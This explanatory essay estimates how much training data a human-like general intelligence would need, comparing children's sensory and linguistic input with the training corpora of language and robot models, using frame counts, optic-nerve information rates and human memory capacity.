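# How much training data would a human-like general intelligence need?

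## The question and the quantities used to answer it

People become generally intelligent by learning. A newborn cannot speak, count or plan, but by age twelve a child can do all three and can pick up a new game from a few minutes of explanation. In principle, one could add up the experience this took. Researchers who build artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have therefore used humans as a guide to how much data or computation a machine would need to reach the same point. Their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

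Language gives the plainest version of the puzzle. By the age of twelve a child has heard at most about 100 million words. An essay on the forum LessWrong, written partly against the views of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, sets this beside the tens of trillions of tokens in the training text of a leading language model. A token is the unit in which such a model takes in text, and is worth about three quarters of a word. Leading open models, the ones whose makers let anyone download them, train on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 11 to 30 trillion words. The data gap, meaning the ratio between the words a model trains on and the words a person meets, then lies between about 110,000 and 300,000. (The essay calls it roughly four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give more than five.)

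Forecasters want to know the true requirement because it would let them use trends to predict when it will be met. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, each tenfold change in the requirement moves the predicted date by about seventeen months.

### How large the training corpora are

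*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. It also places the larger model three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, so the figure is a fair guide to what a near-frontier system uses. Epoch AI's table of training datasets lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025. The top of the range is less certain. The LessWrong essay gives 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, while Epoch AI gives 30 trillion. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that is far above the other figures and comes without a derivation, so it seems wiser to leave it out.

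Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super used less, at 25 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text (*Open-Source Speed Demon*), and Moonshot's model used 15.5 trillion (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Smaller efforts also use trillions of tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 8.2 trillion, and the European consortium OpenEuroLLM used about 10 trillion for a model released in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*).

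Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year over the long run. The largest published open corpora have not kept up that pace recently, with 36 trillion tokens in spring 2025 and 33 trillion in 2026. A shortage of text does not directly explain this, since Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

Developers disclose the size of a training corpus more often than its contents. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of disclosures. In 27 of these releases, developers published the trained model but little else. They gave the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 and the mix of languages for two, but for none did they give the mix of subject matter to the standard required. The five datasets listed by *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open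 project, total about 21.6 terabytes, of which only 5.3 are ordinary web and question-answering text. Much of the rest is worked mathematics, reasoning about code, planning, games and rewritten text. The "33 trillion tokens" are therefore not all people talking to each other, and can be compared only loosely with a child's words.

### The units

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into **tokens** before the model processes it. For prose, *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 0.24 tokens per byte, where a byte is about one English character. By that rule, the 40 gigabytes of web text used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 come to about 9.6 billion tokens, close to the 11 billion in Epoch AI's table. The count also depends on the tokenizer. The 12.5 trillion tokens reported in *Motif 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers its developers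 compared. Image counts are even harder to compare, because an image token is a small patch of the picture or a code standing for one, and some datasets count whole pictures instead. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) says that such counts can be compared directly only within one domain.

**Parameters.** A parameter is one adjustable number in a network. The straight line y = ax + b has two, a and b. The model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Kimi (2026). Writers on this subject often compare a parameter with a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, though nobody knows how many parameters correspond to one synapse.

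**Training.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss, which training aims to lower, is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, lowering the loss per word by ΔL multiplies the probability of a whole text of n words by e^(nΔL). An improvement of 0.01 therefore makes a 1,000-word text about 22,000 times more probable.

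A **FLOP** is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The usual approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, also uses this formula. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, so N is 49 billion. With 33 trillion training tokens, its training compute is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about fifty times as much.

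**Priors.** A prior is anything a learner brings to the data, including its built-in structure, that favours some conclusions over others. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6 expects 8 because they favour simple rules, although the next number could be 17. A learner without that preference would have no reason to expect one more than the other, and seeing more numbers would not help, because the next one would always be just as uncertain.

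**Sample efficiency** is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small language model trained on 13 billion tokens, about 2% of the 600 billion used to train SmolLM-135M, a model of the same size. It reached 87% of SmolLM-135M's average score on six tasks. This is not a 46-fold gain in sample efficiency, because the model trained on less data scored lower and the last few points may take the most data to gain. The report itself warns against reading the ratio that way. Sample efficiency also depends on the learner's priors. The LessWrong essay points out that the same network can look very inefficient when it starts from random parameters and very efficient when it starts from good ones, so a figure for sample efficiency means little unless we know what the learner started with.

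The **raw data rate** of a video feed is the number of bits per second it carries uncompressed. Its **information content** is what remains after everything predictable is removed. A feed of a blank wall has the same raw data rate as a feed of a busy street, but its information content is close to zero.

The storage size of a text corpus can be several times its information content. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts four bytes for each of the 8 trillion tokens in the first training stage of SmolLM3, another small open model, which gives 32 terabytes. The LessWrong essay counts two bytes per token for storage, which would make the same corpus 16 terabytes. For information content, it assumes one bit per character, or four bits per token, which would make the corpus 4 terabytes.

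Even the lowest of them depends on the predictor. Magic measured how many bits per byte of unfamiliar text various models failed to predict. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figure was 0.40 on research papers and 0.20 on program code, well under the essay's one bit. A better predictor would leave fewer bits unpredicted, so any stated information content is an upper limit set by the best predictor tried so far. A stream that gives a newborn a lot of new information may give an adult very little.

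### A learner, a stream and a standard

Every estimate of how much data a general intelligence would need depends on what the learner is, what experience it receives, and what counts as success. Many disagreements about the answer come from unstated differences over one of these.

A common comparison sets a teenager, who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, against self-driving systems, which train on billions of miles. If we count data from the first driving lesson, the teenager needs far less. If we count from birth, the teenager has also had some seventeen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. The essay takes Byrnes to be impressed by the first comparison, but he replied that he too thinks it unfair. He argues instead that nobody has an algorithm that could spend eighteen years' worth of time in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive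 in thirty hours. The essay's author answered that a much larger version of an existing method might manage it with about two years of varied real driving, and gave this a 60% chance. Their disagreement about the algorithm became clear only after they had agreed on which data to count.

The standard is the hardest part of the question to define, because "human-like general intelligence" has no agreed meaning. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak found that people use "artificial general intelligence" to mean anything from a perfect score on school and IQ tests, to a system that works as well as an above-average employee in many remote jobs, to conscious or superintelligent machines. Four meanings matter for estimates that start from human experience.

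- *Matching a child.* The relevant experience ends at ten or twelve, and the count is at its smallest.
- *Matching an average adult.* This adds years of schooling and work, though probably less than another order of magnitude by most measures, since an adult of forty has lived only three or four times as long as a child of twelve.
- *Matching an expert in every field.* No person has ever done this, so there is no human example to count. Suppose there are a thousand fields. If nothing learned in one helps in another, the requirement is a thousand expert lifetimes; if nearly everything carries over, it may be little more than one. The choice of standard has then opened a range of three orders of magnitude before any measurement begins.
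- *Matching a person's outward behaviour.* Here the natural data are records of what people say and do, and how a person came to do it drops out of the question. The answer depends on which behaviour one tests and for how long. At guessing the next token of a text, language models were already better than people in 2022, according to the LessWrong essay.

How reliable the system must be matters as much as which tasks it must do. Barak notes that a model that is right 95% of the time may still go astray in a conversation of more than twenty steps. If the errors are independent, it gets through twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if it is right 99% of the time at each step. Such gains can require far more parameters and training data. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error, or loss, from both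 quantities. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes an early scaling law in which doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. Loss doesn't directly measure mistakes in conversation, so these figures can't be applied directly to Barak's example. But when loss falls this slowly, a modest change in the required reliability can change an estimate of the data needed more than any correction to the count of a child's words.

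### What the human example proves

D(L, S) is the smallest amount of experience on which a learner L reaches a standard S, and H is the amount of experience in an ordinary childhood. If S is the standard of a child, nearly all children reach it with H, so their success is not due to luck. D(human, S) is therefore at most H, and the best possible learner also needs no more than H. This proves that some physical system can reach S with a human amount of data.

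H is enough data for one kind of learner, but it does not determine D for a different one. A language model given exactly a child's experience might fail because it lacks something the child brought to that experience. Whether H is enough for another kind of learner has to be tested by experiment.

It also doesn't show that less data would fail, because H is what children happen to get, not necessarily the least they need. Some evidence suggests that people can do with much less of certain kinds of data. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision accounts for more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. Yet he observes that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If this is right, most of the bits in H are unnecessary even for a human learner.

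The figure for machines has the same weakness. DeepSeek's use of 33 trillion tokens shows only that this amount was enough for what V4 can do. Text has been plentiful, and the LessWrong essay argues that developers have usually found it cheaper to add new text than to get more out of what they had, so they have had little reason to look for the minimum. They may also have used more computation than necessary. Magic reports matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model on Magic's own prediction tests with about fifty times fewer FLOP. The data gap is therefore a ratio between amounts that were enough for two different learners to meet two different standards, and neither amount is known to be necessary.

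Showing that an amount of data is necessary takes a different kind of argument. For instance, if a learner must gain a certain number of bits of information that it did not start with, its training data must contain at least that many. Calculating this bound requires figures for the learner's prior and for what it must know to meet the standard, and both are much harder to measure than the number of words a child hears.

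## Counting a human life in frames

Geordie Rose and Suzanne Gildert, co-founders of the Vancouver robotics company Sanctuary AI, made a simpler estimate. They counted everything a person senses in a lifetime and asked how large a model that data could train. This description relies on a second-hand account of their argument, so some details may not be exactly theirs.

In the thought experiment, a robot has a body and senses like a person's. A frame is a snapshot of everything sensed at one moment, including sights, sounds, touch and the position of the limbs. A model trains on the frames of a human life by predicting each frame from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next token. The robot then uses the model to predict its own next frame and moves to make that frame happen. If the predictions are good enough, the robot does what the person would have done.

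The sum has four steps:

- A year has about 32 million seconds. At 30 frames a second, 70 years contain 32 million × 30 × 70, or about 67 billion frames.
- At 1,000 tokens per frame, this comes to 67 trillion tokens, which Rose and Gildert round up to 100 trillion.
- At ten tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb from research on scaling laws, 100 trillion tokens suit a model with 10 trillion parameters.
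- The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If one parameter stands for one synapse, a brain-sized model needs 1,000 trillion tokens, or ten lives.

Without the rounding, the answer is about 15 lives. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | Tokens in one life | Parameters they suit | Lives for 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no rounding) | 67 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 15 |
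| 10 tokens per frame | 0.67 trillion | 67 billion | 1,500 |
| 100 tokens per frame | 6.7 trillion | 670 billion | 150 |
| 10,000 tokens per frame | 670 trillion | 67 trillion | 1.5 |
| Waking hours only (16 a day) | 45 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 22 |
| Stopping at age 7 | 6.7 trillion | 670 billion | 150 |
| Stopping at age 20 | 19 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 52 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 67 trillion | 3.4 trillion | 30 |

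The estimate depends most on the number of tokens per frame. Raising that number from 10 to 10,000 changes the estimate by a factor of 1,000, while counting only waking hours, stopping at age 7 and doubling the tokens per parameter together change it by a factor of 30.

The figure of 1,000 tokens per frame has the least evidence behind it of any input to this estimate. A square picture 512 pixels wide, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 1,024 patches, so at one token per patch, 1,000 tokens is roughly one small photograph. The position of the body adds little. In Koetsier's 2023 interview, *Sanctuary AI humanoid general purpose robot*, Rose says the company's Phoenix robot has about 75 controllable joints, which would take about 75 tokens at one per joint. A sharper picture would need more than 1,000 tokens, but a good encoding might need far fewer, because most of a frame repeats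 the one a thirtieth of a second earlier.

Placidi (2026), in *A life is worth 10^x tokens*, counts useful concepts instead of frames. Twenty years at 18 waking hours a day contain about 470 million seconds. Placidi guesses that a child picks up ten useful concepts a second and a twenty-year-old one every hundred seconds, and uses an average of one a second. Placidi also assumes that each concept is equivalent to a sentence of about ten tokens, which gives a total of 4.7 billion tokens. Rose and Gildert's rate of 30,000 tokens a second gives 14 trillion for the same waking hours, or 3,000 times as many.

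Placidi concludes that current text datasets already contain about as many concepts as a person encounters by age 20. This seems to rest on a mistake. The essay equates 10 trillion tokens with 10 billion concepts, but at ten tokens per concept, that many tokens would make 1 trillion concepts, about 2,000 times the human figure.

### What the sum assumes

**The estimate assumes that one parameter stands for one synapse.** If one synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, the estimate rises from 15 lives to 150, and if ten synapses are equivalent to one parameter, it falls to 1.5. A deeper problem is that people learn from far less data than the rule of ten tokens per parameter calls for. By the estimate's own figures, a brain with 100 trillion synapses receives 67 trillion tokens in 70 years, or about two thirds of a token per synapse. A seven-year-old has received less than a tenth of a token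 per synapse and can already talk, plan and play. So either a synapse is worth much less than a parameter, or the brain learns more from each token, or it starts with a good deal already in place. On any of these readings, "ten lives" is how much data would suit a very large network that learns as current ones do, not how much a human-like learner needs.

**The learner has no prior.** The sum assumes that the model starts from random parameters, but robot experiments show that earlier training can make a large difference. In April 2026 Generalist, a robotics company, compared versions of its models on three jobs: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Its GEN-0 model succeeded 19% of the time on average with no earlier training, and 64% of the time when it had first trained on a large store of recordings of people working with their hands. A newer model, GEN-1, reached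 99% after only about an hour of robot data for each job. The step from 64% to 99% also involved better algorithms and more computation, so the step from 19% to 64% is the cleaner measure of what earlier training adds.

Toyota Research Institute found a smaller effect of the same kind in *Pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning*. Models first trained on almost 1,700 hours of robot data needed three to five times less data to learn new tasks in difficult settings.

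**One life prepares the learner for situations they have never encountered.** Predicting the next frame can teach a skill. Import AI (2024) describes a two-legged robot that walked around San Francisco, controlled by a model trained to predict the next piece of its sensor and movement data. But walking is one skill, and the person in the thought experiment may never have cooked a meal or driven a car.

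Some evidence suggests that such models can go beyond their data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that received five minutes of demonstrations in which people brushed a block into a bowl. The robot swept with a banana when it was given one instead of a brush. When it was given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it in, although Generalist searched descriptions of 1.9 million training scenes and found nothing close to this.

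That model's earlier training, however, covered homes, warehouses and factories, and so the habits of many people. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also found that robots benefited from more diverse recordings as well as longer ones. Seventy years of one person's frames are therefore probably less useful than the same number of hours from thousands of people. Adding frames from nine more lives would help mainly because they come from different people.

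A recorded life also contains few examples of how to recover from a robot's mistakes. A robot that drifts slightly from what the person did will see frames the person never saw. Its next prediction will then be worse, and the error can grow.

**Behaving like a person is general intelligence.** Rose's own standard, given in Sanctuary AI's *Building an Ecosystem Designed to Build a Human-Level AI*, a post from about 2023, is the "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. It measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A perfect imitation of one person would pass the test only for the few jobs that person had held. People are general because they can learn other jobs, usually over weeks or months. At 30,000 tokens a second, a month of frames is about 78 billion tokens. GEN-1.5 works from the last 30 seconds, which at the same rate would be 900,000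 tokens. To learn a job the way a new employee does, a frame predictor would need a memory tens of thousands of times longer, or it would have to keep training while it worked.

Rose and Gildert concede that the robot would have no explicit world model, meaning no separate representation of objects and causes in which it could try out an action before taking it. This is a large concession for Rose in particular, who writes in the Sanctuary post that robots need such models to think before they act, and doubts that larger language models will produce common sense. The company had integrated Cyc, a system of tens of millions of hand-written rules about everyday life, into its software, so Rose was evidently not relying on frames alone.

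Rose's doubts have a mixed record. In the interview with Koetsier, Rose recalls expecting next-token models to stop improving before they became useful, and says a friend at OpenAI who was sure of the opposite was right. A model that predicts frames well may have to learn something about objects and causes anyway, even if nobody can locate that knowledge in it. Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that comes close to Rose and Gildert's design. GR00T 2 predicts future video and the robot's movements together, and uses what it learns about physical interactions to choose actions.

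### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how long robots would take to collect as much data as language models use. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Someone reading text at 250 words a minute, day and night, would cover 13 trillion words in that time, or about 18 trillion tokens, which is within the range of recent training corpora.

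Robots need recordings that pair video with the commands sent to their motors, and the internet has no comparable stock of these. People usually make them by teleoperation, steering a robot through a task by remote control. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many robots and their operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting a robot's equivalent of a chatbot's training data would take 100,000 years. Teleoperation is also hard to speed up because eight hours of work yield only eight hours of data, as Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Potter adds in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that every recording needs both a robot and an operator, that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

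The estimate depends heavily on treating an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot experience. A reader takes in between five and six tokens a second, while a robot recording frames at Rose and Gildert's rate takes in 30,000. If we match tokens instead of hours, the 18 trillion tokens of text correspond to about 19 years of frames, and the 100,000-year gap nearly disappears. This conversion is no more reliable than Goldberg's, since a second of video may teach a robot very little. But their results differ by a factor of more than 5,000, and nobody has measured which is more accurate.

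Goldberg's figure is also an amount that developers happened to use for language, so it does not show how much data a robot needs. In the interview, Goldberg says that robots will probably need much more because physical skills are more complex. That may be right, but Goldberg gives no calculation.

Two other sources of data looked unpromising in 2025. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, but exact finger movements are extremely hard to recover from flat images. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips but badly for handling objects, because a simulated grip that is off by less than a millimetre can cause a real robot to drop a glass. Goldberg proposed combining learned models with conventional engineering, putting robots to work, and letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had gathered 22 years of data in four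 years this way while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is well above the one-year figure, but it covers a narrow range of tasks.

### What robots have learned so far

Since then, companies have collected far more data, mostly by recording people instead of robots. Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025, was adding more than 10,000 a week, and passed half a million by April 2026. The data came from cheap devices that people wear while they work. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours from handheld grippers and another 7,200 from real robots. Nvidia has a million hours of first-person video with tracked head and hand movements, and has released a tenth of it, according to O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. *Open-HumanWAM* mentions another model, Dyna-2, trained on a million hours of human video. Collections from robots are much smaller. Zhang (2026),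 in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, reports nearly 30,000 hours from a Beijing centre with more than 150 robots.

A million hours is 114 years, so if recordings of people count, Goldberg's gap has shrunk from five orders of magnitude to about three. If only recordings of robots count, the gap is still more than four orders of magnitude, because the Beijing collection is 3.4 years long.

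Whether recordings of people should count depends on whether robots learn from them. Tracking the hands during recording avoids having to recover movement from flat video, though O'Shei notes that the data still lack touch and the forces at each joint. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested whether robots learn from such recordings by training five versions of a model on between zero and 7,831 hours of first-person human video, while keeping the robot data, the number of training steps and the demonstrations of each task the same. Success on four real tasks that required skilled hands rose with each increase in human video. With 20 trials per task, any single rise could be luck, but four in a row probably aren't. *Open-HumanWAM* cites a study, HumanScale, in which human recordings sometimes worked better than the same number of hours from robots.

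It is less clear how much further this can go. Generalist fits the error in predicting the next movement with the formula L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where D is the amount of data used in the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants for a given task. Halving the error takes four times as much data if α is 0.5, but about 1,000 times as much if α is 0.1. A smaller error in predicting movements also does not translate directly into more finished jobs.

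The best results so far are on simple tasks. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of wallets, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task and ten small training steps, it reached 83%. Generalist says that GEN-1's 99% success rate does not extend to every task it has tried, and that some jobs would need higher reliability.

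Simulation has also improved. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that a robot played real soccer after more than 140 years of simulated practice, which fits Goldberg's view that simulation works for whole-body movement. But *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables, the kind of work for which Goldberg thought it unreliable. GEN-1.5 could also copy some tasks on a real robot from a demonstration recorded in a simulator, although its earlier training included no simulated data.

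These collections have now reached the scale of Rose and Gildert's thought experiment. Seventy years, including sleep, is about 613,000 hours, so a million hours is more than one and a half lives. Robots trained on these collections can't do most of what a child can, but this is not yet a fair test of the idea, because the recordings cover mainly work with the hands rather than whole lives, and the models may be too small. At Rose and Gildert's rates, GEN-0's 270,000 hours would come to 29 trillion tokens, enough for a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. The largest model in Generalist's published comparison of sizes had 7 billion, about 1/400 as many. In that comparison, the model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while the larger ones continued to learn.

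## How much information the senses deliver and memory keeps

The frame count depends on a guess about how much information one frame holds. Nerve recordings give a firmer estimate, because everything a child sees reaches the brain through the two optic nerves, and physiologists can record what nerve fibres carry. But information is lost at every step between the eye and memory, so the total depends heavily on where one measures it.

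### LeCun's child and the text corpus

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, uses a count of this kind to argue that text alone will not produce human-level AI. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, set it out as follows:

- By age four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
- The two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them. At 10 bytes a second each, they carry 20 megabytes a second. (A byte is eight bits.)
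- Over 58 million seconds, this comes to about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes.
- A large language model trains on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes.

On these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model, having overtaken it after about 300 waking hours. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month, LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

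Two years later, in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) gives each fibre one byte a second instead of ten, which lowers the child's total to 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. The text has grown to 3 × 10^13 tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, a figure that already appears in the slides of LeCun (2025). The child's total is now only about a quarter larger than the text's. The lower fibre rate reduces the child's lead by a factor of ten, and the larger corpus and longer tokens reduce it by another factor of 4.5.

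Other versions of the later sum are within a factor of two of this one. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun as saying that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second. That makes 5.8 × 10^13 bytes in four years, which he rounds up to 10^14. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a Paris conference in 2026 that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision as all the text on the internet contains.

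LeCun still advised people who want human-level AI not to work on language models, but the argument for that advice has to change. If a child takes in fifty times as much data as a text model, that suggests the model is short of data. If the two amounts are equal, a shortage of bytes can't explain what the models lack, and the argument has to depend on the kind of data a child gets.

### What the optic nerve carries

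LeCun changed the rate per fibre more than any other input, and physiologists have measured that rate in animals. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed guinea pig retinas films that imitated natural motion, such as an object passing by or the small movements of an eye at rest. During the films, they recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve.

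A cell's spikes vary during a film, partly because the picture changes and partly because the cell is noisy. To separate the two, the team showed each 20- to 27-second film 60 to 100 times. Any difference between two showings of the same moment must be noise. Subtracting the noise from the total variation, both measured in bits, leaves the information that the spikes carry about the film, which was 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell.

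Koch and colleagues then multiplied the rate for each cell type by the number of cells of that type. The 6,000 or so "brisk-transient" cells, for instance, send about 13 bits a second each, or 78,000 together. All 100,000 fibres in the guinea pig's optic nerve send about 875,000 bits a second. The human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, so it would send roughly 10 million bits, or a little over one megabyte, a second, Live Science reported.

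This supports LeCun's later figure of one byte a second per fibre. His earlier figure of ten bytes, or 80 bits, is closer to the most a fibre could carry. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), particularly strong stimuli can drive ganglion cells to 50 spikes a second. At about two bits a spike, this gives 100 bits a second per fibre. The fibres of a child looking around a living room will usually carry much less.

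The human figure has two weak points. Koch's team treated every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene, so the sum counts some information more than once. The figure also assumes that human ganglion cells send information at the same average rate as guinea pig cells, though the human retina has a dense central patch for fine detail that guinea pigs lack. The rate per cell looks sounder. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice, against 6.2 in retinas outside the body.

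Estimates further along the visual pathway are much lower. *The restless brain* estimates that 10^10 bits a second fall on the retina, 10^6 leave it, and only 10^4 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. The last number is hard to believe as a measure of nerve traffic. If about a million fibres enter the visual cortex, each would carry a hundredth of a bit a second, or about one informative spike every three minutes at two bits a spike. The number may be better read as an estimate of how much of the signal the cortex uses.

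In June 2026, the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency repeated LeCun's calculation for a twelve-year-old, using Koch's rate. It assumed 200 million waking seconds and counted the two eyes as 1.2 eyes because they see nearly the same scene. This gives 12 million bits a second, or 300 terabytes by age twelve, which is about four times the 80 terabytes in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens at two bytes a token. Using LeCun's 2024 figures for both the child and the text would give a ratio of about 170.

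The essay also compares the child's data with the information content of the text. At four bits a token, the corpus shrinks to 20 terabytes, and the ratio of the child's data to the text grows to 15. The author guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might double that ratio.

The factor of 15 compares two figures calculated in different ways. The text figure excludes whatever a good predictor could have guessed. Koch's method excludes noise but not predictable input, so the thousandth look at a bedroom wall counts as much as the first. Improving only the text predictor would widen this mismatch. At the 0.40 bits per byte that Magic measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on research papers, the corpus would hold 8 terabytes and the factor would rise to 38. An equally good video predictor would reduce the child's figure too, perhaps by much more. The corrected calculation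 therefore supports only the rough claim that by age twelve a child's eyes have sent the brain at least as many bits as a large text corpus takes up on disk.

Counting data at the receptors, before it reaches the nerve, gives a much larger total. In *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, Cruz y Celis assigns 10 bits a second to each of the eye's 130 million light receptors. Over 30 years, including sleep, this makes 153 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Touch adds almost 5 petabytes, from 4 million receptors at 8 bits a second, and hearing adds 0.17 petabytes, at the data rate of a compact disc. Smell and taste add very little. The total is about 159 petabytes, or 32,000 trillion tokens of five bytes each.

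Cruz y Celis offered this as a high estimate, and commenters explained why it is too high to use. The retina discards most of what its receptors pick up, so the brain cannot learn from it. One commenter started instead from the 10 million bits a second carried by the optic nerve, subtracted 30% for sleep, and got about 0.8 petabytes over 30 years, or 157 trillion tokens. That was roughly 100 times what language models were trained on at the time, and is about five times the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4.

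### Ten bits a second

Far less information shows up in what people do. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of human performance from most of a century and found that the rates cluster around 10 bits a second. The method is to work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, and to take the logarithm. Some of their examples:

- An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is 10 bits a second.
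- In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder took 5.5 seconds to study one, which is 12 bits a second.
- A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate was 18 bits a second.
- Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

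Some rates in the survey are higher than the headline figure of 10 bits a second. The rate is 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But even a fivefold difference is small compared with the gap that Zheng and Meister want to explain. They estimate that a single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. They round the input to 10^9 bits a second and the output to 10, which gives a ratio of 10^8.

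The lower rate depends on deciding in advance which differences matter. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key changes the text and counts as information, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not. A typist also sits upright, breathes and adjusts the force of each finger, and none of this is counted. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the rate would be hard even to define for activities such as dancing. Ten bits a second is therefore a fair measure of how fast people make choices in tasks with a right answer, but not of everything the brain does with its input. It also comes from practised adults, some of them world champions, who have already done most of their learning.

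### What people remember

Zheng and Meister nevertheless use the rate to estimate an upper limit on how much a person can know. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would collect about 3 × 10^10 bits, or 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the pace of a champion card memoriser, but that person's rate was 18 bits a second, which would give 7 gigabytes. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and if each can store 5 bits in its strength, together they could hold more than 50 terabytes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats this contrast between the brain's huge capacity and the small amount stored. The synapse-based figure is an upper limit on memory because it assumes that every combination of strengths is possible and useful.

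*How Much Do People Remember?*, by the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), used memory tests to estimate how much information people retain. Participants read passages or looked at pictures and later had to recognise or complete them. Sensitive tests like these detect even vague memories, and comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material corrects for guessing. Dividing the information retained by the study time gave a rate of one to two bits a second. Over the 1.5 billion or so waking seconds in a 70-year life, that adds up to 1.5 to 3 billion bits, and forgetting lowers the total. Landauer's several estimates were all around 10^9 bits, or roughly 125 megabytes.

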